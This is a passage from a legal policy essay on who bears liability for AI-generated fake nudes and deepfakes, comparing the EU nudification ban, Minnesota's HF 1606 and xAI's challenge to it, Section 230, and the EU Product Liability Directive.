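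Small developers have a different objection, which is that a fixed cost takes a larger share of their revenue. A $10,000 filter would take a fifth of the revenue of a firm that earns $50,000, but 0.02 per cent of the revenue of one that earns $50 million. A rule that firms must hold enough money to cover the worst case would be even harder on small developers. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such rules can exclude people who ought to be allowed to take part. For example, a chemical plant might be able to cause millions of dollars of damage but have expected losses of only about $100,000. Requiring its owner to hold $2 million would exclude firms that could easily pay for the expected losses.

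Small firms deserve help with these costs, and a public body could supply a shared filter. But exempting them would be a mistake, because a nudify service may also be small. The duty should depend on what a product does rather than how much its owner earns. A two-person company that edits photographs of strangers creates more risk than a large one that generates landscapes.

Requiring companies to take precautions does not excuse offenders, though some critics worry that it does. An offender might say that the app let him do it, just as some of the men in Flynn's interviews blamed the woman for posting her pictures. But he is still responsible for what he chose to do, as a burglar is when the landlord should have mended the lock. The greater danger in practice is that prosecutors or victims will pursue only the company because it is easier to find. A court can reduce that danger by letting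 the company recover money from the offender.

### Dividing the duty and the bill

If only one party has a duty to prevent abuse, nobody else has to act when it fails, but if the duty is loosely shared, each party can wait for the others. A legislature can avoid both problems by giving each party a specific task. For example, the deployer could check outputs and the platform could remove reported pictures. The legislature then has to decide who pays when several parties fail.

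Suppose the fake nude did $90,000 of harm. A court finds the colleague 60 per cent responsible, the nudify service 30 per cent, and a platform that ignored the woman's complaint 10 per cent. The colleague can pay only $9,000, and the service has vanished.

| Rule | Colleague pays | Platform pays | Woman receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sole responsibility (the colleague) | $9,000 | Nothing | $9,000 |
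| Shared (each pays only its own share) | $9,000 | $9,000 | $18,000 |
| Joint and several (each is liable for the whole) | $9,000 | $81,000 | $90,000 |

Under joint and several responsibility, the woman can collect her full damages from any party at fault, and that party must then try to recover the others' shares from them. Critics object that a platform with a tenth of the responsibility pays nine-tenths of the bill, which encourages lawyers to look for the richest defendant. But somebody has to bear the missing $72,000, and under the other rules it is the woman, who did nothing wrong.

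The barge case had a similar problem. Hand divided the loss from the sinking equally among the tug's owner, the company that had chartered the tug and the barge's owner. The law capped the tug owner's liability, so the charterer risked having to cover any shortfall. The barge's owner had to bear a third of its own loss because it had carelessly left no one on board, but that part of the ruling would not apply to a woman whose only contribution was having a portrait online.

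The rule for dividing liability also affects who takes precautions. Suppose a developer could prevent the $90,000 of harm by spending $60,000. If the developer and the platform always pay half each, the precaution would save the developer only $45,000, so it would do nothing. Shavell shows that liability for carelessness works better. If the platform has taken proper care, a careless developer faces the whole $90,000, so it will spend the $60,000. A company that is both developer and platform faces the whole loss under either rule.

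Joint and several responsibility therefore seems most defensible when applied to parties that were themselves careless. A legislature could limit it further, for example to companies that knew about the abuse and failed to act, so that a platform that answered complaints properly would owe nothing.

These rules help little when nobody knows which company's product caused the harm, as with many cloned voices. Shavell describes a method in which each company pays in proportion to the probability that it caused the harm, which courts may estimate from its market share. A voice-cloning company with 40 per cent of sales would pay 40 per cent of the loss. But a company that checks every speaker's consent would then pay as much as a careless rival of the same size. To correct for this, a court would need to know how often people misuse each product, and the companies hold most of that information.

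## How recent laws divide the duty

Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have recently put part of the duty on companies, but they use different tests. The EU considers a generator's purpose and the company's safeguards. Minnesota would fine companies for what their users can make, although a court has put its law on hold. Older American law protects websites from liability for what their users post, but it may not protect a company whose model makes an image.

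### What the EU ban covers

The EU's ban on systems that make fake nudes and child abuse material began to apply on 2 December 2026. Michael McNamara, one of the two members of the European Parliament who led the work on the ban, said that victims used to have to look for a remedy after finding a picture, and that the law was now "stopping it at source" (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*).

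The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds a ban to the AI Act's list of prohibited practices. The ban covers systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent. A parallel ban covers systems that make child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent.

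The recitals, which help courts interpret the binding articles, explain what the ban covers. Material is realistic if the person's face, voice or body is credible, however odd the setting. A photorealistic nude of someone standing on the moon would count, but a cartoon of the same scene would not. Intimate parts include exposed buttocks and female breasts. The ban does not cover a picture that reveals none of these and shows no sexual activity, so it would probably not have covered many of the bikini pictures that Grok made in January. It also allows brightening an existing nude but not making it more revealing.

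The ban partly solves the legal problem that led Thorn to suggest indirect tests for child abuse material. The regulation exempts cases where national law recognises a right to make such material, and its recitals give police work and testing for compliance with the ban as examples. But testers still depend on what each country's law allows.

The ban doesn't cover the call in which the father hears his daughter's cloned voice, because the call is not sexual. It doesn't cover political deception either.

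### Providers and deployers

Under the AI Act, a company that offers an app under its own name is the app's provider, even if another company built the model inside it. The colleague who made the fake nude is not a provider, and because he used the service for personal purposes, he is not a deployer either. The ban therefore does not cover him, and his conduct is a matter for criminal law.

A provider breaks the ban by offering a system whose purpose is to make the forbidden material. It also breaks the ban if its system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and can make such material without significant technical modification, as a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system's design, training or features. The safeguards must account for foreseeable misuse, and the provider must correct misuse that it observes or that others report.

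A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material. An estate agent who brightens photographs of flats using an image editor with weak safeguards has not broken it, and neither has someone whose image editor produces a nude by accident. A magazine that gets around an image editor's strong safeguards to make a fake nude of an actress has broken the ban, but the software's provider may not have.

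These laws divide the duty more by who controls the product than by who is to blame. The company that can change the product has to make it safe, and a business that only uses it doesn't have to check that the company has done so. The weakness is that a business that knows its editing tool will undress people on request can keep using it for lawful work without telling anyone.

### Three invented products

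The ban is easiest to apply to an app that advertises that it can undress anyone in a photograph. Its purpose is abuse, so nobody needs to examine its filters. Under the recitals, a system intended for intimate images should reliably collect and demonstrate the depicted person's consent. A box that customers tick to declare that the person has agreed does neither. A service that lets adult performers make images of themselves could comply by checking that the customer is the person depicted.

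The second product is a general image model that has filters and runs on its developer's own computers. Since the Grok episode, no such developer can plausibly claim that requests to undress people are unforeseeable. The argument will be about whether the result is reproducible and whether the safeguards are adequate.

Suppose the filters let through 2 per cent of forbidden requests. A single request will almost certainly fail, but a user who tries 50 times will probably get a picture. Whether the outcome is reproducible depends on whether a regulator considers one request or one persistent user. The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material. The recitals are less strict and accept measures that match the state of the art and sufficiently reduce the likelihood of abuse.

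Comparison with competitors will probably matter most. If a rival with a similar product lets through 0.1 per cent of requests, the developer will struggle to describe its 2 per cent as the state of the art. It could improve its position by closing accounts after repeated refusals. The recitals list usage restrictions and abuse detection among the possible safeguards, along with data cleaning, refusal training and filters on requests and results.

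The ban does not limit how many lawful requests the developer may refuse. The recitals place medical images, virtual clothes-fitting and some artistic nudes outside the ban, but a cautious company can still block them, and the threat of a large fine gives it a reason to.

The third product is an altered open-weight image model. The original developer cleaned its training data and trained the model to refuse. A user then trained it further on pornography and published the result as a tool for undressing people in images. That user is now a provider, even if the tool is free. The tool's purpose is abuse, and the AI Act's exemption for open-source systems does not apply to prohibited practices.

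The original developer is probably safe if the alteration was a "significant technical modification", but the regulation does not define that phrase. Deleting one line of code to switch off a filter is surely not significant. Training a small add-on file is harder to classify because it changes what the model can do, but someone with a good home computer and a guide can do it. If regulators treat such training as insignificant, few open image models will comply. If they treat it as significant, a developer can release a model knowing that others will alter it this way within a week.

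The article covers design and training as well as current control, so a developer can't avoid responsibility merely by giving the model away. But the duty to correct misuse depends partly on how the developer released the system, and the recitals give open-source release as an example. This is fair to a developer that cannot recall its model, though it also lightens the duty for a company that chose a form of release it could not correct.

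The ban applies to AI systems, and under the AI Act a model becomes a system only when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. A person who uploads only the altered model file could therefore argue that it is not yet a system. A regulator might answer that the file has no other use. The outcome would matter to sites that host thousands of such files.

### Fines and guidelines

Fines can reach 35 million euros or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms. For large companies, the percentage sets the maximum once turnover passes 500 million euros. Jarovsky points out that firms just above medium size get the lower figure under the marking rule but the higher one under this ban.

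| Company | Turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Small nudify service | €2 million | €140,000 |
| Firm just above medium size | €100 million | €35 million |
| Large developer | €10 billion | €700 million |

A nudify service makes its money from abuse, yet it could be fined as little as a few weeks' revenue. Such a small fine protects honest small firms from ruin, but it gives a dishonest one little reason to stop if it expects authorities to take a year to find it. An order to withdraw the system from the market would matter more, provided that hosts and payment companies also act on it.

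The European Commission has published draft guidelines on how the bans apply, and anyone can comment on them until 8 January 2027. The guidelines will not bind courts, but they could settle much of the argument about the filtered model by explaining what "reproducible" means, how regulators should test for it and which kinds of further training count as significant. Until they are final, a developer has to judge its own safeguards against a standard that already applies.

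### Who enforces the EU ban

The European Commission's AI Office supervises AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as well as systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Grok falls under the AI Office for both reasons. National market surveillance authorities, the type of body that checks whether toys and electrical goods are safe, supervise most other systems.

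The AI Office can inspect premises, demand access to a system, and fine a company up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover for each day it fails to comply. If a national authority asks it to look into a company, it has up to four months to say whether it will, whereas the worst of the Grok surge was over in about two weeks. The AI Office can also start work on its own initiative or after a complaint, but nobody yet knows how quickly it will move.

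National authorities enforce the ban against the typical nudify service, which runs a downloaded model on rented computers. The gaps in enforcement are at this national level. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament had warned in a letter a week earlier that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban. Belgium has chosen its telecoms regulator for the central role, but its parliament has not yet passed the necessary law or scheduled a vote on it. According to Grüne's *Nudifier-Verbot startet in 7 Tagen* (2026), a press release from Austria's Green party, Austria had still not named an authority, although the deadline was 2 August 2025. Two Green members started the letter, which asked the Commission to enforce the ban actively instead of waiting for complaints.

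Victims don't depend entirely on these authorities. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* explains that people can complain to the AI Office about systems within its remit, or enforce the ban directly in court. But suing an anonymous operator abroad has the same drawbacks as suing an anonymous offender, and most victims don't know which service made the picture.

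The ban does not cover the app stores, search engines and advertising platforms that lead customers to nudify services, unless they also provide such a system. The Commission used the Digital Services Act for these companies. That law requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. On the day the ban began, the Commission sent requests for information under that law to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, asking how they keep nudify apps from spreading and stop users, including minors, from downloading them. The requests are a first step, not a finding that any of the companies broke the law.

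### Minnesota's ban

Minnesota's HF 1606, which took effect on 1 August 2026, has a similar aim and a simpler rule. It forbids website operators, software developers and others to let users make realistic images of an identifiable person that show an intimate body part not shown in the original photograph. The state can seek up to $500,000 per violation, and victims can sue for damages. Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), drawing on local reporting, reports that the state Senate passed the law unanimously and only one member of the House did not support it.

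On its face, Minnesota's prohibition depends on what users are able to make. The EU's second test would excuse a provider whose adequate filter failed once, but under Minnesota's rule that provider would depend on leniency from a court or the attorney general. Minnesota's rule is easier for victims to use because they don't have to show what the state of the art was.

A flat rule with a high penalty also encourages companies to refuse too much. If a company earned ten cents a picture and expected to owe $500,000 for each failure, it would refuse any request with more than a one-in-five-million chance of abuse. In practice the incentive is weaker, because the state would not find every failure or ask for the maximum each time. But xAI told the court that it would suspend features for users in Minnesota because of the risk of fines.

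### xAI's challenge

xAI sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on 27 July 2026. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a page that tracks the case, lists two claims, both under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. One is that the law restricts speech because of its content. American courts allow such a restriction only if it is narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest. The other is that the law is overbroad, meaning that it forbids a substantial amount of protected speech along with the speech that the state may forbid.

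The overbreadth claim is strongest where nobody is harmed, such as when an adult wants a nude picture of herself or an artist works from a photograph of a model who agreed. If the law makes no exception for such cases, it covers more than abuse. xAI also says its image tool, Grok Imagine, has "rigorous protections" against undressing real people, and it has sued users it accuses of evading them.

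Minnesota argues that the law is constitutional and that xAI lacks standing, meaning xAI has not shown that the law harms it in a way a court can address. xAI's description of its own safeguards gives some support to the standing argument, because a ban on such pictures would not affect a tool that never makes them. xAI could reply that no filter is perfect and that each failure might cost it half a million dollars.

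The state can also point to *State v. Casillas* (2020), in which the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld a law against sharing real intimate images without consent. The court applied the strictest constitutional test and accepted that protecting people from this invasion of privacy was a compelling interest. But the defendant was a man who had shared images of a particular woman, and the court did not decide whether a state may punish a company that supplies a tool.

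On 31 July, federal judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law immediately, because xAI had waited almost three months after the governor signed it. On 4 September he refused a preliminary injunction, which would have put the law on hold during the case. MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) quotes his view that the constitutional questions "are complex". He did not say which side was likely to win, and relied instead on xAI's delay, the lack of irreparable harm to the company and the public's interest in the law.

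xAI appealed the same day. On 2 October the federal appeals court for the region, the Eighth Circuit, put the law on hold until it decides the appeal, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Its order was one sentence long and gave no reasons. The judges may doubt that the law is constitutional, or they may simply have wanted to avoid fines while a hard question was open. The order is therefore weak evidence about how they will rule. There appears to have been no decision on the appeal by early December, so the state cannot enforce the law for now.

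### Hosts and generators in American law

A company that only hosts a harmful picture has a strong defence in the United States. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 stops courts from treating a website as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If the woman in the portrait sued the social network over her colleague's post, the network would usually win. Congress can add duties by law, as it did with the 48-hour removal rule in the Take It Down Act.

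Section 230 protects online services only for information from another "information content provider", which the law defines as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. A nudify service takes an ordinary portrait and supplies the naked body, so it seems at least partly responsible for the result. The company's best answer is that the user chose the photograph and asked for the change, and the software merely carried out the request, as a word processor would.

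*Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com*, a 2008 appeals court decision, offers a test of that answer. A website for people seeking flatmates required users to state their sex and sexual orientation and used the answers to match them. The court held that the site had helped to develop that part of the listings and could be liable if that part broke housing law. The site kept its protection for an open comments box, where users wrote whatever they liked. On this reasoning, a company loses protection when it contributes to what makes the material unlawful. The generator contributed the nudity that makes the fake harmful.

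A chatbot that repeats a false claim from a web page is a harder case, because the claim came from someone else and the model may only have rephrased it. During arguments in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 might not protect AI-generated material, but the Supreme Court decided the case without ruling on the statute.

No appeals court appears to have settled whether Section 230 protects companies that make generators, and defendants have not always raised that defense. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a radio host sued over a false accusation that ChatGPT had invented. The company won without relying on Section 230, partly because the journalist who received the accusation had not believed it. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued over a chatbot's part in her son's death. The chatbot's makers argued that its words were protected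 speech, and the judge declined to accept this at an early stage. xAI's challenge in Minnesota also appears to rest only on the First Amendment. Companies may be saving the Section 230 argument for later, or they may think it is weak.

*Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) could affect a company that both generates media and runs a platform. A federal appeals court held that TikTok's recommendations to a ten-year-old girl were the company's own expression, so Section 230 did not protect them. Other appeals courts have treated recommendations differently. If recommending someone else's video counts as the company's own speech, a picture that Grok makes and posts from its own account seems an even clearer case.

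European law draws a similar line. The Digital Services Act protects hosts from liability only for information that users provided. In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court in Germany issued an order against xAI after Grok made a false statement about the funding of Campact, a campaign group. The court held xAI responsible for what Grok's account had posted. The order was preliminary and concerned defamation rather than pictures, but the court treated a generator's output as its operator's own statement.

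### When a generator is a defective product

EU countries must apply a revised Product Liability Directive to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The directive lets a person injured by a defective product claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product, which the 1985 directive it replaces did not clearly do. The claimant doesn't have to have bought or used the product, so the woman in the portrait could claim, as a pedestrian could if hit by a car with defective brakes.

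The main limit is the kind of damage it covers:

| Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Death or physical injury | Yes |
| Medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| Damage to private property, or destruction of private data | Yes |
| Money lost without any injury or property damage | No |
| Loss of privacy on its own | No |

If the woman develops diagnosed depression, she may have a claim under this directive. If she is humiliated and changes jobs but has no diagnosed illness, she probably has no claim under it, though national privacy law may help her. The father who sends £5,000 to a caller using a clone of his daughter's voice has lost only money, so a father in the same position in the EU could not use the directive to recover it from the voice-cloning company.

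The manufacturer is whoever develops a product or has it developed and sells it under its own name. A company that supplies a defective component can also be liable, so a victim might have a claim against both the maker of a photo app and the developer of the model inside it. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and offers it to others also counts as a manufacturer. The person who altered the open-weight model would therefore be responsible for the altered version. The directive excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside commercial activity. This protects volunteers, but it means people harmed by their software cannot claim under the directive.

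If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can claim against an importer or the manufacturer's EU representative. An online marketplace can be liable as a last resort if consumers would reasonably think it supplied the product itself and it fails to name a responsible firm within a month. An app store might be liable on this basis, depending on how it presents the app.

The woman would still have to show that the generator was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. A court can presume a defect when a product fails to meet mandatory safety requirements. If courts accept that the new EU ban is such a requirement, a finding that the provider broke it might help her a great deal. The manufacturer would probably answer that the product did what a criminal told it to do. The directive takes account of foreseeable use, including some misuse, but its examples are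 lapses of concentration and the behaviour of children. Courts will have to decide whether deliberate abuse, which is less like these examples, also counts.

If she gets past that point, the manufacturer must pay her for all the damage that its defect and the colleague's act caused together. It can then try to recover part of that sum from the colleague. This is close to joint and several liability, and it protects her if the colleague has no money.

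### Why election-deepfake laws have fared worse

American courts have been harder on laws against political deepfakes. The leading case began with a parody advertisement that Christopher Kohls made with a clone of Kamala Harris's voice. In September 2024, California passed two laws. AB 2839 let candidates, officials and people who received a deceptive election deepfake sue anyone who knowingly distributed it with malice. AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label such material.

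In *Kohls v. Bonta*, the federal judge John Mendez blocked most of California's AB 2839 in October 2024, writing that it "acts as a hammer instead of a scalpel". The law allowed parody only with a label, and the required text was so large that it would have filled the screen in Kohls's video. Mendez thought California could rely on less restrictive means, including existing defamation law and answering false speech with true speech. In August 2025 he struck the law down for violating the First Amendment. He also struck down AB 2655, which required platforms to police their users' election posts, because it would have treated platforms as the publishers of those posts, which Section 230 forbids.

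After the two rulings, Section 230 may defeat a state law that puts the duty on the platform, and the First Amendment may defeat one that puts it on the person who posts. A narrower law against deceiving voters about the date or place of an election would have a better chance, because it would not restrict satire or political argument. The penalties for the fake Biden call in New Hampshire avoided much of this difficulty because they were for breaking caller ID rules, which apply regardless of the message.

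In *Kohls v. Ellison*, a federal judge refused in January 2025 to block Minnesota's older law on election deepfakes. Kohls could not show that the law applied to his labelled parodies, and Mary Franson, a state legislator who sued with him, had waited 16 months after it passed to challenge it. The Eighth Circuit upheld the refusal. Neither court decided whether the law was constitutional. The same appeals court later put the nudification law on hold, even though Judge Frank had faulted xAI for a delay of about three months. The appeals court gave no reasons, so it is unclear whether the shorter delay affected its decision.

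A law against fake nudes should fare better in court than one against political fakes, because it restricts much less lawful speech and courts have accepted a strong privacy interest in intimate images. The Eighth Circuit may have to decide whether these reasons are enough to support a duty on toolmakers.

### Who owes what

The table compares each party's duties in early December 2026. "Maker" means the company that offers the generator under its own name, and "private user" means someone in the colleague's position.

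| Law | Maker | Business that uses the generator | Platform that hosts the result | Private user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on nudification and child abuse material (in force) | Must not offer a system made for abuse, or one that foreseeably produces it without adequate safeguards | Must not use a system for that purpose | Nothing under the ban; the largest must reduce risks under the Digital Services Act | Nothing under the ban; national criminal law applies |
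| EU marking rule, Article 50 (in force) | Must mark output in machine-readable form | Must disclose deepfakes | Nothing | Nothing |
| EU Product Liability Directive (from 9 December 2026) | Must compensate for covered damage from a defect | Nothing, unless it substantially modifies the product and offers it to others | Nothing for hosting a picture; a marketplace may be liable for a product as a last resort | Nothing |
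| US Take It Down Act (in force) | Nothing, unless it is also a covered platform | Must not publish the images | Must remove reported images within 48 hours | Must not share the images or threaten to |
| Minnesota's HF 1606 (on hold) | Must not let users make the images | The same, if it lets others use the generator | The same, if it also offers a generator | Nothing under this law |
| California's election laws (struck down) | Nothing, unless it distributed the fake | Would have been liable for distributing deceptive fakes with malice | Would have had to remove or label them | The same as a business |
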